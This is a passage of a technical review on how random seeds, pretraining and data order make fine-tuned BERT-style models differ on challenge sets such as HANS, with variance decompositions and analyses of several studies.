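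In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) had earlier analyzed the same 100 models, with a less clear-cut result. They measured how far each model's representations were from those of the model that did best on lexical overlap, and checked whether more distant models also had more different HANS scores. With CKA as the measure, the rank correlation was 0.36 at layer 1, 0.66 at layer 7 and 0.19 at layer 12. Two other measures also gave their highest correlations in the middle layers. The two analyses can both be right, because the final layers may differ most overall while smaller differences in the middle layers follow the HANS scores more closely.

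CKA can also miss important differences. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues deleted directions from the last layer's representation in a pretrained BERT model, starting with those in which it varied least. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA measured a larger change than it does between models pretrained with different seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using the representation had fallen from 80% to 63%. High CKA similarity in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers are the same.

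Both analyses compared whole models, but a study of the parts within one model casts doubt on the idea of two rival strategies. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and removed attention heads to find smaller networks that gave similar answers to the full model on ordinary data. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds. With half of the components removed, all the smaller networks came within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on "if" clauses in HANS ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, they still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the HANS subcases tested.

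Nine attention heads appeared in every one of these smaller networks, and several of them linked words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed three of the nine from the full model, its accuracy on HANS subject-object swaps fell from 86.7% to 3.6%, while its MNLI accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. Removing the heads should have improved HANS accuracy if they only implemented a shortcut. The result suggests that the model's handling of word order depends on the same parts that detect shared words. A good run may therefore share many components with a bad run and use extra ones that the bad run lacks. This evidence comes from a model that did better on swaps than any of the 100 runs, so it may not describe them exactly.

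### Detecting a run's strategy early

Juneja and colleagues grouped the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to test whether those in the smaller group only needed more training to reach the larger one. Some models in the smaller group that lay near the boundary drifted toward the larger group. Models near the center of either group moved further into that group, so more training of the same kind would probably not have changed their group.

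If a run's group is settled before training ends, a researcher might be able to identify a bad run early and stop it. Two findings make this more plausible. First, convexity gaps computed on the *training* data also predicted the HANS scores of the MNLI models, so the method needs no challenge set once the groups are known. Second, in *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a BERT model on the same examples in the same order, but slightly altered one copy's weights at a chosen point in training. The earlier they made the change, the higher the barrier between the finished models.

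This is not yet a working test. The evidence on movement during training comes from QQP, where the two groups hardly differ on the challenge set, and Kwok and colleagues did not use MNLI or HANS. The convexity gap is also measured between two models, so a researcher would need reference runs whose behavior was already known. Juneja and colleagues used about 500 hours of processor time to fine-tune the 100 QQP models and another 114 hours for each full set of comparisons.

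Behavior may also change later than one would expect from the weights. Bhaskar and colleagues found that their model's MNLI accuracy leveled off early, while its HANS accuracy began to rise much later. A run that will eventually use word order could therefore look like a failure if it is tested on HANS too early. Measuring the weights might avoid this mistake, but only if the run has already entered its final region by then.

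### Whether the region explains the strategy

The best evidence that barriers reflect different strategies comes from image models whose strategies the experimenters controlled. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to each training image, whose position indicated the correct label. Models trained with the box relied on it, and their accuracy dropped sharply when the box moved to a random position, while models trained without it were unaffected. No straight line of low loss connected the two kinds of model, even after the researchers reordered the neurons. But these models' strategies differed because their training data differed, while the 100 BERT runs all used the same data.

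Lubana and colleagues also found *curved* paths of low loss between the two kinds of image model. Juneja and colleagues found such paths between good and bad BERT runs, and most models along them did poorly on lexical overlap. The groups are therefore separate only in the sense that loss is higher along the straight path between them.

The 12 models may just be slightly worse at the task in general. They average half a point lower on MNLI, or about 49 of the development pairs. That gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group, compared with 1.9 times for the gap on HANS. Keeping only runs with more than about 84.2% on MNLI would have excluded all 12, along with perhaps a sixth of the larger group. Juneja and colleagues counter that the groups overlap less on HANS than on MNLI, and that runs with better MNLI accuracy tend to do worse on constituent pairs. The second point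 is stronger, because a general lack of quality would not produce that pattern. But they used the same MNLI data to form the groups and to compare their accuracy, which makes the two explanations harder to separate.

Even if the groups matched the HANS scores perfectly, that would not show that the region causes the strategy. Something early in training could lead a run to use word order and push its weights toward one region. The distance between two models' weights is another possible explanation, since it grouped the 100 runs very clearly and predicted their HANS scores. Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between distance and barrier height in their fine-tuned BERT models, so the two measures are not interchangeable. However, the researchers did not test which measure is associated with a difference in strategy.

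Juneja and colleagues came close to an intervention when they trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. This largely removed the separate groups but shifted the lexical overlap scores only slightly. A small shift would be expected whether or not the region affects the scores, because only 12 of the original 100 models were in the smaller group, and raising them to the larger group's average would have lifted the overall mean only from 28% to 30%.

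The two groups may also be specific to BERT. RoBERTa has the same architecture but was pretrained for longer. Its MNLI runs did much better on lexical overlap and formed no clear groups, although the barriers between runs were about as high as BERT's. Juneja and colleagues suggest that more pretraining may help, but it does not always reduce barriers. On two of the tasks that Kwok and colleagues tried, the barriers were highest when fine-tuning began from the most heavily pretrained BERT checkpoint.

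Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, found no barriers when they fine-tuned T5, another Google language model, on MNLI with different data orders or different initial weights. But they repeated each comparison only three times. If T5 runs split 88 to 12, as the BERT runs did, the chance that none of three random pairs would contain runs from both groups is about half.

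## Why accuracy on template-built tests varies most

The 100-run experiment measured how much one model's accuracy on one challenge set varied with the seed. To see whether other models and tests vary as much, Zhou and colleagues trained eight models with ten seeds each and scored every run on 12 challenge sets, counting the six parts of the Stress Test separately. Six of the models were the base and large sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The other two were ESIM, a recurrent network that predates BERT, with and without pretrained word representations. Every run used the same training set, MNLI and SNLI combined.

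The table gives mean accuracy in percent over the ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test | Pairs | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 84.7 (0.24) | 90.0 (0.17) |
| SNLI-hard | 3,261 | 81.3 (0.40) | 84.4 (0.30) |
| HANS | 30,000 | 62.3 (1.51) | 75.9 (0.99) |
| Stress Test, numerical reasoning | 7,596 | 39.0 (3.76) | 61.3 (5.25) |

SNLI-hard contains the SNLI pairs that a model cannot get right from telltale words in one sentence alone. Researchers selected these pairs for difficulty, but people wrote the sentences, and accuracy varies across seeds only a little more than on MNLI. The spread is several times larger on HANS and the numerical set, where programs generated the pairs. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the larger spread, since RoBERTa-large beat BERT-base by 22 points on the numerical pairs, yet its runs differed more from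 one another.

On EQUATE, a test of reasoning about quantities, BERT-base's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.66 points on the 1,384 pairs from natural sources such as news and Reddit, and 3.47 points on the 8,318 synthetic pairs, even though the larger set should give steadier scores. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because the synthetic set includes Stress Test items. Judging by the sizes of the synthetic set and the Stress Test's numerical set, about nine tenths of the synthetic pairs are the same numerical pairs as in the table.

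### Comparing tests of different sizes

If a run's success on each item were independent of its success on the others, the standard deviation of its accuracy would fall with the square root of the number of items. To compare tests of different sizes, Zhou and colleagues removed this effect and expressed the result relative to MNLI:

normalized deviation = [SD(test) / SD(MNLI)] × √[size(test) / size(MNLI)]

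For BERT-base on HANS, the ratio of standard deviations, adjusted for test-set size, is (1.51 / 0.24) × √(30,000 / 9,815) = 11.0, using rounded figures. The highest ratio in the study is 27.38, for RoBERTa-large on the numerical pairs. Zhou and colleagues describe this in their introduction as a variance more than 27 times that of the standard development set, but the formula compares standard deviations. The corresponding ratio of variances is 27.38², or about 750.

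The formula assumes that items are independent, a weakness they acknowledge in a footnote. HANS items are far from independent, so adding pairs does little to steady the score. Generating four times as many pairs from the same templates would hardly change the standard deviation but would double the normalized deviation. Some of the 11.0 for HANS therefore comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's decision to generate 1,000 pairs per template. Without the adjustment for size, the ratio is 6.3.

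Zhou and colleagues conclude that the same tests are unstable for every model. This holds for the six Transformer models, but plain ESIM is an exception on HANS, with a normalized deviation of only 0.82. Its runs averaged 49.9%, almost exactly the score of a model that always answers "entailment", and when every run fails in the same way, changing the seed has little effect on accuracy.

The pattern also appeared outside NLI but was weaker. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and its challenge version, AddSent, adds a misleading sentence to each passage. With SQuAD as the baseline, the normalized deviation on AddSent was 2.61 for BERT-base and 1.78 for XLNet-base.

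### Splitting the variance

Zhou and colleagues traced the instability by splitting the variance of accuracy into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Accuracy on a test of N items is the average of the Cᵢ. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances between all its terms, including each term's covariance with itself, which is its variance. Every pair of different items occurs twice, so

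Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i < j. The first part comes from items that change from run to run on their own. It shrinks as the test grows, because it adds up N terms and divides by N². The second part comes from items that change together, and it need not shrink, because the number of pairs grows about as fast as N².

Suppose a test has 100 items and each is right in half of the runs. If the items are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy is √(0.25 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the items are always all right or all wrong together, every run scores either 0% or 100%, and the standard deviation is 50 points, even though each item is just as unstable as before.

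The next table applies the split to BERT-base. The middle columns are square roots, in percentage points, so they add up only when squared.

| Test | Pairs | Total | Single-example part | Covariance part | Equivalent number of independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 5,500 |
| SNLI-hard | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1,800 |
| EQUATE, natural | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 1,100 |
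| Stress Test, word overlap | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 440 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 130 |
| Stress Test, numerical reasoning | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 | 60 |

The last column follows from the others. With independent items, the total variance would equal the single-example part, which is the average variance of an item divided by N. The equivalent number is how many independent items, each as unstable as the real ones, would produce the total that Zhou and colleagues observed. For HANS it is

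30,000 × (0.10 / 1.51)² ≈ 130.

The 30,000 pairs in HANS carry about as much information about how much runs differ as 130 independent pairs would. Because 0.10 is rounded, the true number could be anywhere from about 120 to 145. The pairs still measure a single run's accuracy on these templates very precisely.

The average variance of one pair, which is the single-example variance multiplied by N, is 30,000 × 0.0010² = 0.030 for HANS and 9,815 × 0.0018² = 0.032 for MNLI. A new seed is therefore about as likely to change the result on a given MNLI pair as on a given HANS pair. Most of these changes cancel out on MNLI, but on HANS large groups of pairs change in the same direction. The numerical pairs are also less stable individually, with an average variance of 0.083.

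The way a test is built can also raise the single-example part of the variation. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examined eight versions of a small language model that differ only in seed. Much of the variation on three multiple-choice tests came from wrong options that the test designers had made nearly as plausible as the right one. When a model rates two options almost equally, a tiny difference between runs can reverse its choice.

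### Items that change together

Zhou and colleagues correlated the predictions for pairs of items over training to find out which items change together. On MNLI the correlations were low throughout, but on HANS, whose items are ordered by template, they formed clear blocks along the template boundaries.

Zhou and colleagues also picked out the two HANS items with the largest covariance across BERT runs. One has the premise "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" and the hypothesis "The author encouraged the lawyer," which follows. The other has the premise "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" and the hypothesis "The senators supported the manager," which does not follow. They present the pair as an example of how similar wording and syntax link predictions.

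The covariance of these two items is 0.278, the largest possible with ten runs, so five runs got both items right and the other five got both wrong. The covariance of two right-or-wrong items is the share of runs that get both right, minus the product of the shares that get each one right. It is greatest when the two items are right in the same half of the runs, which gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The usual sample estimate divides by one less than the number of runs, which raises this to 0.25 × 10/9 = 0.278.

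A general preference for "entailment" can't explain this match, since it would help a run on the first item and hurt it on the second. The match may easily be a coincidence rather than a sign that five runs learned that "though" commits a speaker to what follows and "thought that" does not. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, so we would expect about one matching pair by chance among just 23 unrelated items that are each right in five runs, and HANS has 30,000 items. The most correlated pair on AddSent also has a covariance of 0.278, which is consistent with this simply being the maximum possible value. The blocks in the correlations are much better evidence because they involve thousands of items.

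The Stress Test shows that items need little in common for their results to vary together across seeds. Its word overlap set consists of varied, ordinary MNLI pairs with "and true is true" added to each hypothesis. For BERT-base, this addition raised the covariance part from about 0.1 or 0.2 points to 0.88. The spelling set also starts from MNLI pairs, but its errors fall on different words, and its covariance part was 0.15. Runs probably differ in how they react to the added phrase, and that difference affects the whole set.

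### Checkpoints and model selection

Accuracy was also unstable during training. Zhou and colleagues saved each run every 500 steps, which gave 117 intermediate checkpoints. Accuracy on MNLI and SNLI followed a smooth curve, while accuracy on HANS and the numerical pairs fluctuated. Neighboring checkpoints of one run could differ greatly in accuracy on the numerical pairs. A run's final score therefore depends partly on when training stops, and Zhou and colleagues think this is very likely one reason final scores differ.

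They then checked whether a checkpoint that does well on MNLI also does well on a challenge set. For each seed, they ranked the checkpoints by accuracy on each test and computed the correlation between the rankings for each pair of tests. Averaged over seeds, the correlation was above 0.95 between any two of the three standard sets. It was much lower between most other pairs, especially between MNLI or SNLI and the numerical or word overlap items. The high correlations are partly expected, since accuracy on all three standard sets rises during training. The low correlations matter more because researchers normally choose a checkpoint by its score on a standard development set. When the correlation is low, that score is a poor predictor of the checkpoint's accuracy on the challenge set.

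An obvious remedy is to use challenge data to choose the checkpoint instead. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of each challenge set to choose the best checkpoint of each BERT-base run, then tested that checkpoint on the other 20%. The table compares this with choosing by MNLI accuracy, showing the mean over ten runs with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test | Checkpoint chosen on MNLI | Checkpoint chosen on challenge data |
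|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6 (1.57) | 64.3 (1.51) |
| Stress Test, numerical reasoning | 41.1 (3.49) | 48.2 (2.64) |
| Stress Test, word overlap | 59.9 (0.88) | 66.0 (2.70) |

Mean accuracy rose, but the runs' accuracies did not reliably become more similar. Their standard deviation fell on five of the 12 challenge sets and rose on seven. Conditions were favorable, since the items used to choose checkpoints came from the same set as the test items. An unlucky stopping point therefore explains some of the low scores, but the runs still differed at their best checkpoints.

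In this experiment, checkpoints were selected within each run, and all ten runs were kept. Keeping only the best run would be more effective on HANS, because a run that does well on most of the pairs will do well on the rest. But the score would then no longer reflect the usual result of training on MNLI and SNLI. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating challenge sets as benchmarks to optimize, because models overfit them easily.

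### When seed variation is only noise

Some differences between runs don't show which run is better. In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) called the variation between runs of ordinary training "harmless and inevitable". A later version, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), keeps the main argument. For the central experiment, Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and the worst.

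Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better classifiers, the networks that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. The best quarter of networks on the first half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean on the second, and the single best network was not above average there. The networks' errors were almost independent across images. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

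To estimate how much the networks differ in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of images from the same source, Jordan derived this formula for a test of n items:

true variance = n/(n − 1) × [Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σ Var(error on item i)]

The expression in brackets is the covariance part of Zhou and colleagues' split, and the factor in front is almost 1 for a large test, so the two papers' quantities are nearly the same. Zhou and colleagues take a large value as a sign that a test lacks variety, while Jordan treats the quantity as a measure of real differences between the runs. On CIFAR-10, its square root was only 0.033 points.

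By Jordan's estimate, the BERT-base runs differ in true accuracy by 0.16 points on MNLI, 1.51 on HANS and 3.74 on the numerical pairs. These figures predict that if each test were split at random, the runs' scores on the two halves would have a correlation of about 0.3 for MNLI and 0.99 for HANS. A run that scored well on one half of HANS would also score well on the other, so the variation there is not noise from a limited number of questions.

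Jordan's argument that variation is inevitable rests on calibration. Suppose that 70% of the runs label each image in some group "cat". The runs are jointly calibrated if 70% of those images really are cats. In a task with two labels, let q be the share of runs that choose the first label for an item. With calibration, a run is wrong on such items with probability 2q(1 − q), while the variance of a single item across runs is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. If errors are also independent across items, then

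Var(test accuracy) ≈ error rate / 2n.

With a 10% error rate and 10,000 items, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points even if all runs are equally good. It closely matched the observed spread on 511 two-label tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

This part of the argument does not hold for the fine-tuned BERT models. If the runs were calibrated together, two runs would disagree about as often as one run is wrong. In the 100-run experiment, each run was wrong on about 16% of the MNLI pairs, but two runs disagreed on only 7%. The runs share too many mistakes, probably in part because they all started from one pretrained checkpoint.

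Variation can also be harmful on in-distribution data. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset with 3,668 training pairs. BERT-base had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but only 0.21 came from real differences, according to the formula. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Keeping the best of several BERT-large runs can therefore give a better model, but with BERT-base this mostly selects runs that happened to suit the validation items.

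### Whether repetition creates the variation

One objection to the HANS results is that the variation is an artifact of a repetitive test. A small difference between two runs would affect only a handful of sentences in ordinary text, but it can change a thousand answers when a program has written a thousand versions of the same sentence pair.

*CONJNLI* (Saha, Nie and Bansal, 2020), a challenge set built without templates, gives this objection some support. It tests inferences that depend on "and", "or", "but" and "nor". Each pair starts with a sentence from Wikipedia, in which a parser found the phrases joined by a conjunction. A program then removed, added or replaced one of those phrases to make the second sentence. People discarded the ungrammatical results, and two experts labeled the rest, which left 1,623 pairs. The right answer often depends on more than the conjunction. For example,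 a Worcester resident and member of the Democratic Party is a member of the Democratic Party, but a record that lasts 9 minutes and 9 seconds does not last 9 minutes.

Saha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI with ten seeds and tested it on the 623 development pairs. Accuracy averaged 64.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.59 points. The single-example part was 0.49 and the covariance part was 0.22, which imply a total of 0.54, so one of the three figures may be slightly off. RoBERTa-base varied more on HANS in the study by Zhou and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 1.02 points, even though HANS has 48 times as many pairs. Saha and colleagues attribute the stability to the variety of their sentences.

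But a stable score can also mean that all runs have learned the same mistake. In a separate check, Saha and colleagues took 100 pairs with "and", changed the premise to "either ... or" and corrected the labels to match. RoBERTa's answers stayed the same for all 100. It seems to have predicted entailment because the premise contained the hypothesis's words, regardless of the conjunction. If the model learns to do this with every seed, its accuracy will be stable even when the sentences vary widely.

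Repetition alone is also not enough to produce a large spread. All the HANS subcases are equally repetitive, but the 100 BERT runs differed widely in accuracy on subject-object swaps and hardly at all on passives. Templates make this difference easy to see because they keep everything else about the sentences nearly constant.

The correlations also extend across templates. Among the 100 runs, those that scored higher on one of four lexical overlap subcases tended to score higher on the other three, which suggests a real difference in what the runs had learned.

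The objection is stronger against the broader claim that a HANS score shows how well a run would handle word order in all kinds of English, because 1,000 pairs from one template are evidence about only one kind of sentence. Later work on larger language models has measured how this kind of repetition affects the uncertainty that comes from a test's choice of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed standard errors that account for related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points, three times the uncorrected 0.44.

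Templates can have an even larger effect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems built from templates. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance decisions with about 45 questions per underlying rule, the questions were statistically equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent ones. That figure describes how precisely the test measures one model, while the similar figure of 130 for HANS describes how much ten models differ.

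### Spread on data without templates

If templates alone caused the large spread, it should disappear on natural data, even data that differ from the training set. Jordan tested this with 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The table gives the standard deviation of true accuracy in percentage points, estimated with the formula above.

| Test images | Standard deviation |
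|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, a shifted set | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, a shifted set with many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.257 |

The three shifted sets have no sentence templates or near-copies made by a program, yet the runs differ on them five to eight times as much as on ordinary ImageNet images. Jordan presents this as an exception to the claim that seeds hardly matter and says the reason is unknown. But the differences are small in absolute terms, and even on ImageNet-Sketch the standard deviation is about a sixth of BERT-base's on HANS as a whole.

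The effect was much larger in speech recognition. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six seeds of a speech model adapted to LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The share of words the model got wrong varied across seeds by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, which consists of recordings by volunteers. None of the six runs had trained badly, and their LibriSpeech scores did not predict their Common Voice scores. So a large spread can occur without templates, although six seeds are too few to measure it precisely.

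Seeds can also differ widely in a kind of robustness that does not involve unusual test data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs for which one can prove that small changes will not alter a network's answer. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between best and worst. The paper then applied Jordan's check by comparing the seeds on a second set of test data. The correlation was 96.3% in one case and 45.5% in another, compared with 3.1% for ordinary accuracy in Jordan's work. At least some of the differences between seeds were therefore real, but how well they carried over to new test data depended on the dataset.

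A seed that improves accuracy on one kind of unfamiliar data does not necessarily improve it on another. Among Jordan's ImageNet classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-R, perhaps because both contain sketch-like images, but only 0.1% of the variance on ObjectNet. These runs do not seem to differ in any general robustness that a test on one shifted dataset could measure.

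## Pretraining seeds, classifier weights and data order compared

All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models started from one pretrained checkpoint, so only fine-tuning could make them differ. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) also varied the pretraining seed. They pretrained BERT-large (340 million weights) five times on the same books and Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI 20 times, which gave another 100 models.

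### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Training and ordinary testing measure only error on data from that source, so they can't distinguish these models, and arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one a researcher gets. This is a problem only if the models behave differently on other data.

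A model with two weights shows how runs can perform equally well on held-out data but differ on a challenge set. It predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data x₁, x₂ and y are always equal. Any weights that add up to 1 then predict y perfectly, both in training and on held-out data of the same kind. But for an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the prediction is w₁, which might be 0.1 in one run and 0.9 in another. In MNLI, word order and word overlap are nearly as interchangeable as x₁ and x₂, because so few training pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic.

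Underspecification also occurs in models simpler than neural networks. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 linear regressions predict the pressure inside a person's eye, partly from genetic variants. There are 129 clusters of variants that usually occur together, and each regression uses one variant per cluster. The choice of variants made little difference for British people, the group that supplied the training data, but a large difference for everyone else. The correlation between a regression's performance in the two groups was only 0.13.

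D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a shortcut improves accuracy on the training source. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks reflect the doctors' judgment, the most accurate model for those photographs has to use them, and every well-trained run should have the same fault. Underspecification should instead produce faults that differ between runs, so D'Amour and colleagues look for that variation and do not treat a low average score as a sign of underspecification.

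The 100 BERT-base runs varied in this way on subject-object swaps. They all failed on passives, but this does not prove that a model must fail on passives to do well on MNLI. Changing the seed produces only some of the models in F*, so D'Amour and colleagues say their method underestimates the problem. Changing other settings, such as the learning rate or the batch size, might produce models that no seed would.

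### Five pretrainings with 20 fine-tunings each

The 100 BERT-large models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on matched MNLI data and between 83.8% and 84.7% on mismatched data. Their scores varied much more on most of the HANS and Stress Test challenge sets.

The models' MNLI scores did not predict which ones would do best on HANS. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests order the models, was 0.07 between matched MNLI and HANS, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. The correlation with matched MNLI was highest for the two sets of spelling errors, at 0.40 and 0.43, probably because a sentence with a typing error is still much like an ordinary MNLI sentence.

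MNLI accuracy and robustness may still be related in general, despite these low correlations. The MNLI scores all lie within one point of each other, and differences that small depend partly on which pairs are in the test set. When models differ more on MNLI, the better one can also do better on HANS. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa-large beat BERT-base by 5 points on MNLI and by 14 on HANS.

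A model's score on one challenge set was also a poor predictor of its scores on the others. HANS had rank correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with the parts of the Stress Test. The exceptions were mostly sets that test nearly the same thing. The matched and mismatched antonym sets had a correlation of 0.8, as did the two spelling sets. The negation and word overlap sets, which both add an irrelevant true statement, had correlations of 0.4 to 0.5. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that MNLI training does not determine many separate aspects of a model's behavior. If so, a good HANS score shows that a model handles the sentences in HANS, but not that it is robust in general.

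### The share of variance due to pretraining

To see whether the pretraining seed mattered, D'Amour and colleagues compared the five groups of models with an F statistic. It divides the variance between groups by the variance within them:

F = 20 × (variance of the five group means) / (average variance within a group)

Even if the pretraining seed had no effect, the group means would differ slightly by chance, because each is an average of only 20 runs. The variance of such an average is a twentieth of the variance of a single run, so the factor of 20 makes the top and bottom of the fraction about equal, and F is close to 1. A real effect of pretraining makes the top larger. If P is the variance due to the pretraining seed and T is the variance due to the fine-tuning seed, then

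F ≈ (20P + T) / T = 1 + 20P/T

and the pretraining seed's share of the total variance is

P / (P + T) ≈ (F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20).

On HANS, F was 4.95, so the share is 3.95 / 23.95, or about 16%. The table gives the result for each test. Where a Stress Test set has two versions, the table uses the matched one.

| Test | F | Share due to pretraining seed | Rank correlation with matched MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
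| MNLI, matched | 1.71 | 3% | |
| MNLI, mismatched | 20.18 | 49% | 0.11 |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% | 0.07 |
| Length mismatch | 4.83 | 16% | 0.33 |
| Word overlap | 9.99 | 31% | 0.08 |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 36% | 0.18 |
| Antonyms | 15.46 | 42% | 0.05 |
| Negation | 19.62 | 48% | 0.17 |
| Spelling errors | 25.11 | 55% | 0.40 |

The paper's table captions define F upside down, as the variance within groups divided by the variance between them. The main text defines it correctly, and the p-values are consistent with that definition because they get smaller as F gets larger. Pretraining mattered most for spelling errors, but anyone who followed the captions would conclude the opposite.

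The pretraining seed accounts for about half of the variance on mismatched MNLI, but that variance is small, with all 100 models scoring within one point of each other. The shares are also rough, because five checkpoints are too few to estimate precisely how much checkpoints vary. By the standard formula, which assumes normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the pretraining seed's share runs from about 3% to 67% for HANS and from 28% to 91% for spelling errors.

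McCoy and colleagues expected models to differ more if each had its own pretraining. On HANS this seems to be true, but the effect is small. P/T is 3.95 / 20, or about 0.2, so varying the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed would raise the standard deviation by only about 9%. On spelling errors the same calculation gives an increase of almost 50%. Fine-tuning one checkpoint many times would therefore capture most of the variance on HANS but less than half of it on spelling errors. The HANS figures are for the whole set, and single subcases such as subject-object swaps may depend more or less on pretraining.

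The pretraining seed also affected how far models relied on stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the same five checkpoints to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between how strongly a model linked professions with women or men and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The pretraining seed accounted for 26% of that variance. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints' overall scores already differed by up to 3.35 points on StereoSet, a test that gives language models a choice between stereotyped and other completions. That is more than the gap between the first and sixth models on the public leaderboard.

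### Classifier weights and data order

The fine-tuning seed determines both the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. To separate their effects, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with every combination of 25 sets of initial weights and 25 data orders on RTE, the paraphrase dataset MRPC and the acceptability dataset CoLA, for 625 runs per dataset. On SST, the large set of movie-review sentences, they used 15 of each. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores, in points, across all runs, followed by the average standard deviation among runs that shared the same initial weights or the same data order.

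| Dataset | All runs | Same classifier weights | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| RTE | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| CoLA | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Fixing either the initial weights or the data order lowered the standard deviation on RTE only from 6.9 to 6.6 or 6.7 points, so each source on its own explains about a tenth of the variance or less. If the two had equal effects that added up, fixing one would have halved the variance and lowered the standard deviation to 6.9 / √2 = 4.9 points. Most of the remaining variance seems to depend on the combination, so initial weights that work well with one data order may work badly with another.

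Some of the remainder may come from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* lists it as a third source of randomness. Its RTE experiment used one seed for the classifier's weights and another for both data order and dropout, with ten values of each. The standard deviation was about the same whichever seed was fixed. If one seed controls both data order and dropout, an effect attributed to data order may be partly due to dropout.

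Some choices were still better than others on average. One set of initial weights ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. On SST, data order mattered more than the initial weights. Dodge and colleagues suggest this could be because a larger dataset has more examples to order and gives the model more updates in which to move away from its initial weights.

MNLI has about six times as many training examples as SST, so data order might matter more on MNLI too. But Dodge and colleagues did not test MNLI or any challenge set. Much of the variation on their three small datasets also came from runs that failed to train, whereas all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' runs did well on MNLI. These results therefore don't show which source of randomness leads one BERT run to use word order and another to ignore it.

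Initial weights and data order also have overlapping effects in pretraining. For *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Independent effects would have given √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105 when both varied. Either source alone seems to produce almost all of the variation, although each figure comes from only five models. The figures also measure loss on ordinary text, not performance on unusual inputs.

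### Pretraining 278 models on a map of cities

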